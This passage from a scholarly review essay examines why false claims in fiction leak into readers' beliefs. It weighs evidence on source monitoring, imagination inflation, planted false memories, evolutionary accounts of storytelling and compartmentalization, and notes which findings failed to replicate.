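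They argue that a lost source cannot be the whole explanation. People know that unicorns are fictional without remembering who told them. And since a book can mix fact with fiction, remembering which book a claim came from does not show whether the claim is true. The quality of a memory does not help much in telling fact from fiction either. In the studies they review, people remembered similar stories with similar imagery and clarity whether the stories were labeled fact or fiction. Elizabeth Marsh and her co-authors similarly note in *Imagine This* (2026) that memories of scenes from films and novels share many properties with memories of lived experience.

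Gander and colleagues therefore add two mechanisms. One is content-based reasoning, in which people judge a memory by whether it fits what they know about the world. Someone who remembers a flying broom can conclude that it was fictional without recalling the book. The other is an associative link, a connection in memory between an item and the concept of fiction. A horned horse is physically possible, but people who have linked unicorns to fiction don't expect to find one. Even source monitoring depends on such a link, since remembering that Hogwarts comes from a Harry Potter book helps only someone who knows that the book is fiction.

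The mechanisms should respond differently to distraction:

| Mechanism | Distraction while reading | Distraction while remembering | What it fails to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-based reasoning | No effect | More mistakes | Fiction that could be true |
| Quick source monitoring | More mistakes | Little effect | Items credited to the wrong source |
| Deliberate source monitoring | More mistakes | More mistakes | Items credited to the wrong source |
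| Link to the concept of fiction | More mistakes | Little effect | Items with a weak link or none |

The framework explains why a reader can avoid believing in Hogwarts and still come to believe that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. That claim is plausible, so content-based reasoning does not exclude it. Tracing it to a novel doesn't show that it is false, because novels contain many true remarks about geography. She has probably linked the sailor to the concept of fiction, but she has no reason to link the ocean to it. Most obvious inventions in a novel would be caught by at least one mechanism, but a realistic factual error could get past them all.

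The associative link is much like the tag that Johnson and her colleagues did without. It also resembles the red tag in Gilbert's library, since Gander and colleagues assume that people treat information as factual unless something marks it as fictional. Nadarevic and Erdfelder's evidence that people tag truths as well as falsehoods counts against that assumption.

The framework has enough mechanisms to explain almost any pattern of errors after the fact, so its value depends on the predictions it makes in advance. Gander and colleagues suggest teaching people new facts and fictions from several sources, then testing their memory for both the source of each item and whether it was fictional. They predict that performance on the two tests will be unrelated. That seems too strong, since their own account allows people to infer that something is fictional by remembering its source. A fairer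 test would include only items whose source people had forgotten, and would exclude any fantastical enough to be recognized as fiction from their content. If people could still tell which of these items were fictional, they must have stored that information separately from the source.

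## Third view: imagining an event can work like experiencing it

A third view is that imagining an event sets off some of the same mental processes as living through it. This would explain why a woman who imagines a tiger in her kitchen hesitates at the door, even though she knows she made it up. If so, imagination can affect how people think and act even when they aren't confused about what is real. On the first two views, by contrast, people absorb false claims because they make a mistake, such as failing to reject a sentence or to connect it with a story.

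### Gendler's cases

In *On the Relation between Pretense and Belief* (2003), the philosopher Tamar Gendler described two regularities in how people pretend, mirroring and quarantine. Mirroring means that a game follows the rules of the real world unless the players change them. In an example from Liao and Gendler, a child who has decided that a blue block is a car will treat a "tree" as uprooted when the block hits it. Quarantine means that what people pretend stays within the game. Gendler called a failure of quarantine "contagion". Sometimes a feeling carries over from the game into real life, and sometimes the imagined content changes what a person notices or expects.

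In her 2006 paper on imaginative contagion, Gendler suggested that contagion was more common than people had recognized. She discussed cases involving visual imagery, motor imagery, emotions about fiction and social priming. Some of these cases are now supported by much stronger evidence than others.

The evidence on visual imagery is solid. *The Prima Facie View of Perceptual Imagination* (Rivadulla-Duró, 2025) reviews brain-imaging studies in which picturing something activated many of the same areas as seeing it, including the first parts of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Motor imagery also has good support. *Does Mental Practice Enhance Performance?* (Driskell, Copper and Moran, 1994) pooled earlier studies and found that mentally rehearsing a task improves performance, though less than real practice does. Few people doubt that fictional films frighten viewers, and the debate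 is mostly about what kind of state that fright is.

Social priming is much weaker. In these experiments, a brief reminder of a social situation or type of person changes what people do next. For example, Stephen Garcia and colleagues reported in *Crowded Minds* (2002) that people who imagined being in a group then pledged less to charity than people who imagined being with one other person. This resembles the bystander effect, in which people are slower to help when others are present.

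Other well-known priming results have since failed to replicate. In a 1998 experiment, people who thought about professors did 13% better on a trivia test than people who thought about soccer hooligans. Michael O'Donnell and colleagues repeated the experiment with 4,493 participants in 23 laboratories and reported in 2018 that the difference was 0.14%. This is a good reason not to rely on the experiment on imagined groups until large studies have repeated it, though it doesn't refute that experiment, which used a different task.

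Some cases of contagion come from outside the laboratory. Fisher, in *Infectious Imagination*, quotes a student actor who caught himself walking around campus with his character's walk and bad attitude. Fisher distinguishes immediate contagion, in which a feeling continues after the performance, from delayed contagion, in which the actor drops the role but it returns days later. He attributes the delayed kind to habit, since actors rehearse a role over and over. This is plausible, but then such cases are weak evidence about imagination alone, because the student had also physically practiced the walk.

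Fisher also argues that quarantine is partly something people do. In dramatherapy, for example, patients formally give up a role at the end of a session by listing the differences between themselves and the character.

### Imagination inflation

In *Imagination inflation*, Garry, Manning and Loftus (1996) tested whether imagining an event changes what people believe about their own past. Participants rated how likely various events were to have happened to them in childhood, such as finding a $10 bill in a parking lot. Two weeks later, they imagined some of these events and then rated the whole list again. Among events they had first rated as unlikely, ratings rose for 34% of those they had imagined and 25% of those they had not. This extra increase in confidence is called imagination inflation.

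Pezdek and Eddy argued in 2001 that the result was a statistical artifact called regression toward the mean. Ratings are partly a matter of chance, so an unusually low rating will probably rise when the person rates the event again, and an unusually high one will probably fall. Pezdek and Eddy repeated the experiment with younger and older adults and found that low ratings rose and high ratings fell, whether or not people had imagined the events.

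Garry and new co-authors replied that regression affects imagined and unimagined events alike, so it cannot explain a difference between them. They also found such a difference in their critics' data, where ratings of unlikely events rose by an average of 1.20 points when people imagined them and 0.76 when they did not. The comparison included only four events, and the difference was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = .04).

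Garry's group reasoned correctly, because the unimagined events were included to measure regression to the mean. But the objection is a useful reminder that the effect is small. In the original experiment, a quarter of the low ratings rose even when participants hadn't imagined the events, and imagining them added only nine percentage points.

Experiments on simple actions provide better evidence, because the researchers know what people really did. In *Imagination inflation for action events* (1998), Goff and Roediger read out statements such as "Break the toothpick". Participants performed some of the actions, imagined performing others and only heard the rest. In a second session, ten minutes to two weeks later, they imagined performing various actions one, three or five times. Some of these actions were new. Finally, they said which statements they remembered from the first session, and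 whether they had performed, imagined or only heard each one.

The more often people imagined an action in the second session, the more often they wrongly remembered performing it in the first. This happened even with actions that had not come up in the first session. Regression toward the mean can't explain the result, because there were no initial ratings and the researchers decided how often people imagined each action.

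The effect also occurs with actions that people are unlikely to assume they had done. *Creating bizarre false memories through imagination* (Thomas and Loftus, 2002) found it with 210 participants and actions as odd as sitting on dice. In *Do you remember proposing marriage to the Pepsi machine?*, participants walked around a campus and performed or imagined actions at various places. Two weeks later, some remembered actions as real after imagining them only once. Another group made the same mistake about actions they had imagined the experimenter performing, so rehearsing one's own movements can't be the whole explanation.

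Goff and Roediger attributed their result to errors in source monitoring, the process of judging where a memory came from. After someone has pictured breaking a toothpick five times, the memory of picturing it may be detailed enough to be mistaken for a memory of doing it. The review *Imagination and Memory* reports evidence for this confusion and for a simpler process, in which imagining an event makes it feel familiar.

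On either account, imagination inflation supports only part of the third view. It shows that imagining an event can leave traces like those of experiencing it, but these participants had lost track of what they had imagined, unlike the woman who knows that her tiger is imaginary.

### Planting a whole event

In 1995, Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell tested whether suggestion could give people a false memory of an entire event. At the time, psychologists worried that some therapists were unintentionally planting memories of abuse. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) describes the method. A relative of each of the 24 participants supplied three true stories from the participant's childhood. The researchers added a false one, in which the participant got lost in a mall at about age five and an elderly woman found them crying. Participants wrote down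 what they remembered of each story, then discussed the stories in two interviews over the next few weeks. Six of them (25%) reported some memory of being lost.

Later researchers used the same method with other events. In *A mega-analysis of memory reports* (2017), Alan Scoboria and colleagues applied one coding scheme to transcripts from eight studies. They classified about 30% of participants as having a false memory and another 23% as accepting the event to some degree without remembering it.

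In these experiments, unlike in studies of fiction, nobody told the participants that the event was unreal. They thought a relative had reported it, which is normally an excellent reason to believe that something happened. The experiments therefore mainly show the effects of trusted but false testimony. To show a failure of quarantine, an experiment would need to give participants some sign that the content was imaginary.

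To measure the effect of imagining, researchers have to vary it while keeping the false testimony the same. Hyman and Pentland did this in an experiment included in the systematic review *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*. They told 65 students that each had once spilled a punch bowl at a wedding. Some students only thought about the event, while others imagined it with guidance. Of those who only thought about it, 12% reported some false recollection and 9% formed full false memories, compared with 36% and 25% of those who imagined it. This effect is much larger than Garry's, perhaps because the students had already been told that the event was real. Imagining may have the most effect when it adds details to something a person is ready to believe.

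### What counts as a memory

People can believe that an event happened without remembering it. Nobody remembers being born, for example, but almost everyone is sure that it happened. Drouin and colleagues describe a model in which a person first finds an event plausible, then comes to believe that it happened, and finally mistakes images or thoughts about it for memories. Someone who says "I must have got lost, since my mother says so" has reached only the second stage.

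Separating false memories from false beliefs can greatly change the results. Shaw and Porter reported that 70% of students had developed false memories of committing a crime as teenagers. When Wade and co-authors (2018) reanalyzed the data and counted false beliefs separately, the rate fell to between 26% and 30%. They also cited an experiment in which people rated their false memories, but not their false beliefs, as feeling similar to real memories.

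In *Lost in the mall again*, Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023) repeated the original study in Ireland with five times as many participants and a coding scheme they had published in advance. They excluded 63 people whose relatives said they might really have got lost, and classified 35% of the remaining 123 as having a false memory. But in *Is It Time To Leave The Shopping Mall Behind*, Szojka (2025) points out that only 8% had a full memory, meaning they remembered all the central details, while the other 27% had a partial one.

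Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin reanalyzed Murphy's data and put the figure at only 4%, or about five people. They found that participants classified as having false memories reported on average a quarter of the suggested details, and that half of the reports might have been memories of real events. For example, a child who never got lost in the shop named in the story might have lost sight of a parent somewhere else. *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* (2025) raises the same doubt, as well as the question of whether participants would agree that they remembered the event.

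Wade and others replied in *Still Lost in the Mall* that human memory is reconstructive. Real memories of being five years old are patchy too, so a test that requires most of the details would probably reject many of them. And if someone moves a real memory of crying in a shop to a mall where it didn't happen, the memory is still partly false.

According to *Unringing the bell*, Murphy's group asked participants yes-or-no questions about whether they remembered each event and whether they believed it had happened. They report high rates of both memory and belief for the false event. This makes 4% look too low as an estimate of how many people felt that they remembered something. But a yes or no answer doesn't show how much they remembered, or whether part of it was true.

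The safest conclusion is that suggestion can produce vivid false memories of whole events, but only in a small minority of people. A larger group has fragments of memory that nobody can classify with confidence. The 35% figure is a reasonable estimate of the share of people who reported at least some memory of the false event, but not of the share who could describe it as they would a real one.

### Mental images treated as perceptions

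If imagining an event works like experiencing it, it should affect people even when they know they only imagined the event. Rivadulla-Duró argues that imagination normally has this effect. The opposing "Innocent View" holds that imagination affects attitudes and behavior only in special circumstances, such as when people engage with fiction, use imagination to solve a problem, or mistake an imagined event for a real one.

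Therapy for phobias is one of the main examples. A person who is afraid of dogs can picture a friendly dog in detail until the fear subsides. After enough sessions, real dogs frighten them less, and in some studies this works as well as meeting a real dog. The patient controls how the imagined dog behaves, so its good behavior is not evidence about real dogs. But patients do learn that they can think about a dog without panicking, which might account for part of the benefit.

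Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. In a 1978 study by John Carroll, people who imagined Jimmy Carter winning the presidential election thought he was more likely to win than did people who imagined Gerald Ford winning. In another study, researchers described a cable television service to homeowners and asked some of them to picture themselves using it. Weeks later, 47.4% of those who had pictured using the service subscribed, compared with 19.5% of those who had only heard about its features.

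A study by Shidlovski, Schul and Mayo comes closer to supporting this view. Participants imagined an event, such as picking up the four of diamonds, and then sorted sentences by pressing keys. They responded faster when sentences about the imagined event shared a key with true sentences than with false ones, even though they acknowledged the event had not happened.

To explain such results, Rivadulla-Duró proposes the Prima Facie View, which builds on Stephen Kosslyn's theory of mental imagery. Kosslyn compared part of the visual system to a screen that can show either live input from a camera or a recording. Whatever appears on the screen goes to associative memory, which identifies it by matching its shape to things the person has seen before. Rivadulla-Duró suggests that associative memory uses the shape of the image but not its source. An imagined dog therefore sets off the same associations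 as a real one, though perhaps more weakly, and any new association with the imagined dog carries over to real dogs. Other processes keep track of the source, which is why the patient never thinks there is a dog in the room.

Rivadulla-Duró adds that an association can lead to a belief because people tend to assume that their associations come from experience, and gives the example of a neighbor who gardens at night. Someone who repeatedly pictures him burying a corpse, without ever believing that he did, may start to feel uneasy around him. If a friend later asks about the neighbor, that person may say he seems untrustworthy, because they take the feeling as a sign of something they have noticed about him.

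This view competes with Gilbert's and Mandelbaum's view that people believe whatever they understand, at least at first. Rivadulla-Duró objects that people with phobias have understood the sentence "dogs are harmless" many times, and usually agree with it, but are still afraid. A vivid image does help them. Picturing someone who looks exactly like one's partner kissing another person is also upsetting, although the claim that a stranger did so is not.

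An experiment by Marcus Wicken, Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson supports this objection. In *The critical role of mental imagery in human emotion* (2021), they measured how much people sweated while reading frightening stories. The stories had a clear effect on most readers but almost none on people with aphantasia, who cannot form mental images. Both groups reacted to frightening photographs. People with aphantasia understand a story about a shark as well as anyone, so understanding alone doesn't seem enough to produce the bodily reaction.

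Gendler's own explanation is that people who only imagine something may also "alieve" it, meaning they react to it automatically in a way that can conflict with their beliefs. Rivadulla-Duró replies that this may describe the fear someone feels while picturing a dog, but doesn't explain why that person fears real dogs less a month later. If the fear weakened because the person's associations changed, then associations can also explain the original reaction, and there is less need for a new kind of mental state.

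Some of the evidence for the Prima Facie View is weaker than the therapy results. Rivadulla-Duró relies partly on studies in which people became less prejudiced toward a group after imagining a pleasant conversation with one of its members. When Richard Klein and colleagues repeated one such study with more than 6,000 people for *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), they found an effect of 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 0.86 in the original. Studies linking fantasies of success to poor results are often correlational, and people who are struggling may fantasize more.

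The view also explains little about the most exact measurements of leakage. It applies to visual images, and a reader can learn that the Atlantic is the largest ocean without picturing anything. It is better suited to the readers of "Murder at the Mall", who may have pictured the stabbing and later felt uneasy about malls. On this view, knowing that the story was invented should not help them much. Readers who form vivid images should also be more affected than those who don't, even if both remember equally well that the story was fiction.

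## Fourth view: leakage is the price of learning from stories

On a fourth view, leakage is a side effect of a useful habit, learning from stories. The earlier explanations treat it as a fault in how people read, remember or imagine. But stories contain true information about places, dangers and people, and a perfect barrier between fiction and belief would keep that out along with the errors. The philosopher Stacie Friend observed in *Narrating the Truth (More or Less)* (2006) that people usually assume *Moby Dick* can teach them a lot about whaling.

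### When trusting stories pays

Suppose that a share *p* of what a genre claims about the real world is true. A true belief is worth *b* to the reader, and a false one costs her *c*. Compared with believing nothing, believing everything gains her *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* per claim on average, which is positive when

*p > c ÷ (b + c)*

If a false belief does as much harm as a true one does good, trusting the genre is worthwhile when more than half its claims are true. If a false belief does three times as much harm, more than three-quarters must be true. The table shows the net value of believing 100 claims, counting each true belief as 1. All the numbers are illustrative.

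| Share of claims that are true | False belief costs 1 | False belief costs 3 | False belief costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | +90 | +80 | +45 |
| 80% | +60 | +20 | −120 |
| 60% | +20 | −60 | −340 |

Only claims that could teach the reader something about the world count here. This excludes truths she already knew and statements about invented things, such as a fictional sailor's childhood.

The harm from errors also depends on the subject. Steglich-Petersen points out in *Fictional Persuasion and the Nature of Belief* that a person can jump away from a snake-shaped branch many times before the wasted effort outweighs one snakebite. If heeding a true warning prevents 20 times as much harm as heeding a false one causes, believing such warnings is better on balance even when only one in 20 is true. For a drug dose mentioned in a thriller, believing a false claim would do more harm than ignoring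 a true one.

A reader could check each claim instead, but that takes effort. If 95% of claims are true and each false belief counts as a loss of 3, even perfect checking would prevent an average loss of only 0.15 per claim. Steglich-Petersen uses the same 95% figure to explain why evolution might have produced the mind Gilbert described, which accepts claims first and checks them later. But he offers the figure as an example, not a measurement, and it covers everything people see and hear. The share of true claims in novels could be much lower.

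Caution helps more if readers apply it mainly to false claims, as they seem to have done in the experiments with careless narrators, than if they apply it to everything. A reader who believed a quarter less of everything in a genre, true or false, would lose a quarter of the net benefit of trusting it. She would be better off only if trusting the genre did her more harm than good, and then she would do better still to ignore it altogether.

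The first of those experiments also allows a rough calculation with real data. Suppose a reader gains one point for each correct answer, loses one for each story error, and loses nothing for other wrong answers. Based on the students' answers after accurate, neutral and misleading sentences, stories like these would improve her score only if at least 65% of such claims were true. If she lost three points for each story error, the threshold would be about 81%. The experimenters had made half the claims false, so under either scoring rule the students would have scored better without the claims.

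### Importing facts and exporting them again

Philosophers describe the movement of facts between fiction and belief as import and export. Readers import facts when they use what they know about the world to fill out a story. Friend argues in *The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds* that readers start from a "Reality Assumption", which holds that everything true in the real world is also true in the story unless the work excludes it. A reader of a detective novel set in London assumes that the city is in England and that the detective has a heart, though the author never mentions either. Friend thinks people could not understand stories without this assumption.

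Authors also import facts into their stories, and readers can export them. Gendler distinguished two ways that readers export facts. A reader may learn a fact that the author deliberately included, much as she would if someone told her. Or she may think through the events of the story and see for herself that something is true.

Exporting a fact from a story depends on assumptions about the author. Currie and Levinson (2017), in *An Error Concerning Noses*, describe three assumptions behind exporting a claim about causes. Suppose the sailors in a novel go without fresh fruit and fall ill. To learn from this that a lack of fruit causes illness, a reader has to assume that it does so in the story, that the author wrote it that way because she believes it happens in reality, and that she is right. If any of these assumptions is false, the reader can still end up with a true belief, but only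 by luck.

*Learning from Fiction* (Currie, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where such trust is reasonable. Someone who reads Hilary Mantel's *Bring Up the Bodies* may come to believe that Anne Boleyn was tried and executed for treason. This belief is fairly safe, because historical novels normally respect the major known events of their period. Believing that Boleyn was as malign as Mantel makes her is much riskier, because the records are unclear about her character and Mantel claimed the right to speculate about motives. Mantel may not have been trying to inform anyone about the execution. Currie and colleagues compare the reader to someone who sees another person take an umbrella and concludes that it is raining. He is relying on the other person to know, even though nobody has told him anything.

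Ichino and Currie (2017), in *Truth and Trust in Fiction*, are less optimistic. They say fiction can shape beliefs through mental shortcuts that bypass reasoning, or by expressing the author's beliefs, which readers take to be reliable. They think inferences from the author's beliefs are precarious even for plain facts, and more so for values, which readers have little hope of checking independently. They also doubt that trust helps much. A friend giving directions has a reason to get them right because someone will follow them, but a novelist can move a river to suit the plot without breaking any promise to her readers.

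Friend (2014), in *Believing in Stories*, accepts that publishers rarely vet fiction for accuracy and that readers are less careful than they should be. She thinks the psychological experiments threaten the idea of learning facts from fiction more than the usual philosophical objections do. She responds by appealing to the skills people use in reading fiction. If a reader believes the whaling chapters because she can tell that such chapters are usually well researched, her true belief is partly due to skill. This defends ordinary readers only to the extent that they have that skill, which experiments would have to test.

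Another philosopher, Neil Van Leeuwen, holds that people import facts even into scenarios they make up themselves. Neil Levy uses this idea to explain leakage in his blog post *Imagination and delusion*. Imagining a plan is useful only if the imagined events unfold roughly as real ones would, so people fill out the scenario with facts about the world. This makes imagination partly a way of forming beliefs, so Levy finds it less surprising that people sometimes come to believe what they imagined.

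Levy's argument doesn't show why a reader should come to believe the sentence about the Atlantic. Someone who imagines leaving her dog with a stranger may rightly conclude that the dog would bark, but not that she has left it with a stranger. A useful imagination has to export the conclusion about what would happen, but not the supposition it started from. The sentence about the Atlantic is not a conclusion that a reader works out from imported facts.

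The beliefs people export from a story can also be no more reliable than those they imported into it. The film *Fail Safe* (1964) shows how an accidental American nuclear attack on the Soviet Union might happen despite the controls at bomber command. Viewers could have concluded from it that such an attack was more likely than they had thought. But according to Currie and colleagues, it is widely accepted that the film's accident depends on misrepresenting the real procedures.

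### Why people might have evolved to enjoy stories

The arguments about trust concern whether people are right to believe stories, while evolutionary accounts try to explain why people want stories at all. Pinker (2007), in *Toward a Consilient Study of Literature*, calls this desire a puzzle. Fiction takes up a great deal of time and people risk confusing it with reality, so one might have expected natural selection to remove the taste for it.

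Tooby and Cosmides (2001), in *Does Beauty Build Adapted Minds*, argue that a simple appetite for truth cannot explain the taste for fiction, since most people prefer novels to textbooks. Yet people do care about accuracy when a text is supposed to be accurate. Nobody would read the *Wall Street Journal* if they knew its figures were false. Fiction also affects some responses but not others, so a lion in a film can terrify viewers without making them run out of the theater. Tooby and Cosmides had taught for years that the arts were an evolutionary by-product. They changed their minds partly because something seems to switch off the normal dislike of falsehood in predictable circumstances, which looks to them like design.

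Tooby and Cosmides suggest that fiction, like play, helps to organize and train the brain. Their theory is about practice more than information, and it predicts a particular kind of leakage. People who have watched the film, for example, may be more afraid of real lions afterward. But Tooby and Cosmides think the mind keeps a story's claims together and separate from its other knowledge, so that false claims cannot easily corrupt that knowledge. On their account, when a reader answers "Atlantic", that separation has failed, and the benefits of fiction do not depend on such failures.

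Mar and Oatley, in *The Function of Fiction is the Abstraction and Simulation of Social Experience*, apply a similar idea to social life. They describe stories as simplified models of the social world, which let readers learn about other people through a kind of experience. If so, reading fiction should improve people's understanding of others. Currie and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. Some experiments found very small effects, and others failed to replicate apparently positive results. Most of the experiments tested people immediately after they read a short passage, although the theory is about years of reading. Studies of habitual readers have a different problem, since people who already understand others well may read more fiction.

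The anthropologist Michelle Scalise Sugiyama instead treats stories mainly as a way to pass on knowledge. According to Steglich-Petersen's summary of her 2001 argument, hunter-gatherers need to know a great deal about their surroundings, and finding it out for themselves is slow and dangerous. A story condenses someone else's experience into a form that is safe to hear and easy to remember. Every known society tells stories, and children learn to follow them by about the age of three without formal teaching, which also supports her case.

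*Oral Storytelling as Evidence of Pedagogy in Forager Societies* (Scalise Sugiyama, 2017) collects ethnographers' reports of what forager stories contain. A Kalapuya story from Oregon contrasts the deer, which runs far away without looking back, with the squirrel, which climbs a tree and then returns to see what frightened it. Aboriginal Australian myths trace journeys across hundreds of miles of desert, some of which the listeners have never seen. Iñupiaq war stories in Alaska include analysis of the tactics used in past battles. Among the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa, stories and myths took up 85% of conversation at night and 6% during the day.

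In many of these tales, the useful part does not depend on the fantastic part. Schniter (2018) quotes a story told by the Tsimane of Bolivia, in which a figure called Dojity turns a woman into salt and her amniotic fluid becomes the salt springs that feed the Pachene River. A listener can learn where to find salt whether or not they believe the rest. Similarly, someone who wrongly believed that squirrels talk to deer would hunt no worse.

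Some evidence suggests that people retain and use this knowledge. According to *Talking Stories*, a University of Oregon blog, a Nez Perce man said he remembered which woods to use for a fire drill from a myth in which Beaver hides fire in certain trees. Some groups also tried to keep stories accurate. Nehalem Tillamook children repeated them sentence by sentence after the teller, and Dena elders tested whether listeners could retell them without help.

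These reports make it very likely that foragers teach through stories, but they are weaker evidence about leakage. Scalise Sugiyama relies on what ethnographers recorded and what storytellers told them, not on tests of what listeners learned. Scalise Sugiyama, Mendoza and Quiroz (2020), in *Ethnobotanical Knowledge Encoded in Weenhayek Oral Tradition*, analyzed 40 narratives from the Bolivian Gran Chaco for information about plants, but they had found those narratives by searching a larger collection for stories about wild plants. Many forager stories, such as accounts of a day's hunting or a past war, are also not fiction. Someone who believes them is trusting a relative or neighbor who claims to know, which is not leakage from fiction into belief.

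Edgar Dubourg and Nicolas Baumard explain the appeal of invented worlds, such as Tolkien's Middle-earth, without supposing that fiction teaches anything. In their view, these worlds appeal to a curiosity about unfamiliar places that evolved because exploring could lead people and other animals to new resources. Invented worlds should therefore appeal most to the people and societies most inclined to explore. If the account is right, readers could enjoy Middle-earth without believing anything new. Currie and colleagues quote the pair as concluding that, for now, it is more reasonable to think that fiction does not affect beliefs. Students repeat planted errors too often for that to be true of isolated facts, but the claim is easier to defend for lasting changes in outlook.

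### A trade-off or a by-product

Even if trusting stories benefits people overall, that may not be why they do it. Memory may store everything in much the same way because keeping track of sources takes a lot of mental resources. Steglich-Petersen compares leakage to seeing a straight stick as bent when half of it is under water. Nobody benefits from the illusion, but a visual system that corrected for it would use more resources than the correction was worth. To show that leakage is more than a similar side effect, researchers would have to find an advantage beyond saving resources.

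Both accounts are consistent with a fixed habit of believing whatever one reads. They make different predictions if trust is flexible. A system that weighs the benefits of learning from stories against the harm of false beliefs should accept more where authors tend to be accurate and less where errors would do more harm, whereas a memory system that simply saves effort should accept whatever is easy to store and recall.

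Some evidence suggests that readers do adjust. Ichino and Currie point out that authors usually keep to the truth about background facts unless they have a reason not to, and according to Steglich-Petersen, readers are more likely to believe background details than the main events of a story. Selective trust in authors would explain this, but readers also scrutinize background details least and, as Gander and colleagues' framework implies, find them harder to recognize as invented. Stories set in fantasy worlds also seem to leak less than realistic ones, and the same two explanations apply. Anne Bartsch and her co-authors, drawing on qualitative research, describe audiences as combining trust with vigilance when they learn from fictional entertainment. Such research can show that people sometimes check what they see, but not how much checking protects them from false beliefs.

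Other results count against a finely tuned trade-off. In a 1999 study by Prentice and Gerrig, readers believed more of a text when it was labeled fiction than when it was labeled journalism, even though journalists are supposed to be accurate and novelists are not. Readers may have read the fiction less critically because they expected no argument, but a well-designed filter should not let more through when the source is less reliable. Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti (2017), in *Fictional Persuasion, Transparency, and the Aim of Belief*, add that people form beliefs from stories even after a warning that these may contain falsehoods.

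Fazio's finding that knowing the right answer did not protect readers is the hardest result for this view to explain, because those readers had nothing to gain by accepting a claim that contradicted what they knew. A memory system that balanced benefits against harms would protect existing knowledge. At present, the finding is better explained by a low-effort memory process that favors whatever came up most recently, even over what people already know.

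A more direct test would put the same false sentence into two novels and tell readers that one author is famous for research and the other for carelessness. It could also vary the penalty for a wrong answer. If readers were weighing the benefit of learning from stories against the risk of error, leakage should fall as the author became less reliable and as the penalty grew. The experiments with narrators come closest to this test, and they suggest that readers adjust only a little. But readers may have assumed that a competent author stood behind even the careless narrators.

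### The just-so objection

Evolutionary accounts like these are easy to invent after the fact. Someone can say the function of stories was to teach people about predators and, if stories turn out to have taught nothing, say instead that they were practice or a way of bringing the group together. Pinker, who is sympathetic to evolutionary psychology, thinks critics would be right to call the usual claims about art just-so stories.

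He proposes a stricter test. Researchers have to work out what design would have helped people reproduce in the environment where they evolved, without using facts about the behavior in question, and then check whether people have that design. Showing that people enjoy a behavior or that it has good effects is not enough. A taste for sweet things passes the test because sugar contains energy, ripe fruit contains sugar, and primates evolved among fruiting plants.

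Defenders can reply that Scalise Sugiyama's account passes part of this test. Researchers can establish, without knowing anything about stories, that foragers need detailed local knowledge and that it is hard to acquire alone. The account then predicts that forager stories will deal with animals, routes and other recurring problems of foraging life. That prediction could have failed, but ethnographers' reports support it. This is good evidence that stories evolved to carry knowledge, though people would probably talk about such things whatever stories were for. It does little to show that natural selection favored leakage from fiction. For that, defenders would need to show that listeners who kept talking squirrels separate from their beliefs also lost useful facts about real squirrels, but forager listeners seem to keep them separate and still learn the facts.

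The cost-benefit argument can hold without an evolutionary history, because people could learn from experience how far to trust each kind of story, just as they learn which friends exaggerate. If they do, someone who grew up reading well-researched historical novels should take in more from a new one than someone who grew up reading careless ones, even if the new novels they read contain the same errors.

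## Fifth view: the barrier mostly holds

The explanations so far all assume that leakage is common enough to need explaining. A sceptic can reply that it is the exception. A reader of a novel about a doctor in London meets dozens of invented people and hundreds of invented events and ends up believing in almost none of them, though she may pick up one wrong fact about the city's history. Judged on the whole novel rather than on a few sentences planted by an experimenter, she has kept fact and fiction apart very well.

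### What stays out and what gets in

Gander and colleagues point out that regularly confusing fact and fiction would make it hard to understand the world or act in it, as happens in schizophrenia and delusional disorder. Their most famous example of such confusion is Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which convinced some listeners that Martians were invading. But those listeners thought they were hearing the news, while readers who make story errors know that they have read a story, so the broadcast is weak evidence about such readers.

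The London doctor is a better test of the barrier than Hogwarts because nothing about her is impossible. Readers would believe she existed if they read about her in a newspaper, but they don't believe it when they read about her in a book they know is a novel. Knowing that a text is fiction therefore makes a large difference to whether readers believe in its characters and plot.

Knowing that a story is fiction may also affect how people read it. Gander and colleagues describe a 2014 brain-imaging study in which Ulrike Altmann and her co-workers labeled short stories as fact or fiction. Brain activity suggested that readers simulated the actions and their outcomes when a story was labeled fact, and thought more about what might have happened and the characters' motives when it was labeled fiction. But brain activity is only a rough guide to thought, and these results don't show what readers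 later believed.

According to the sceptic, the falsehoods readers pick up from fiction are mostly incidental details that a careless author might have meant as true. A reader who believes the sentence about the Atlantic has trusted an author who made a mistake, as she might trust a faulty encyclopedia. She hasn't confused fiction with reality. If this is right, plots, controversial themes and claims that readers know to be false should have little effect on what they believe.

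### Incorporation and compartmentalization

In the 1980s, George Potts and his colleagues studied how people store new information from their reading. Readers might incorporate it into their general knowledge, or they might compartmentalize it, storing it with the rest of the text and apart from that knowledge. Readers who compartmentalize a fact should retrieve it more easily when they are already thinking about the text. Researchers can test this by asking about the fact either among other questions about the text or among unrelated ones. Readers who have incorporated the fact should answer about equally fast in both settings.

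Gerrig and Prentice examined this question in *The Representation of Fictional Information* (1991), using short stories to introduce fictional facts. In their first experiment, these facts slowed readers' judgments about the real world. This suggested that readers had incorporated the facts into their general knowledge, because facts stored entirely apart from it should not interfere with it. But in the second experiment, readers' memories of the fictional information kept some features of compartmentalization. Gerrig and Prentice concluded that readers form hybrid representations, which combine features of incorporation and compartmentalization.

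Neither result settles the dispute. Someone asked whether mental illness is contagious may remember a character saying so, dismiss the remark, and give the right answer slightly late. The delay would show that the story had come to mind, but not that she believed it. The signs of compartmentalization are ambiguous too. People who learn several facts from one documentary may also recall each one more easily when thinking about the others, even though they believe them all. A link between a fact and a story doesn't mean that the reader has marked the fact as untrue.

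However, a hybrid memory would explain why readers in the standard story experiment could know an answer came from the story and still think they had known it beforehand.

### An episode of *The X-Files*

If the sceptic's view is right, an openly fictional drama will not persuade viewers that its outlandish theme is true. Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018) tested this in *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* with a 44-minute episode of *The X-Files*, though they expected the opposite. In the episode, the investigators Mulder and Scully discover that a worldwide elite is using alien technology to take over the United States.

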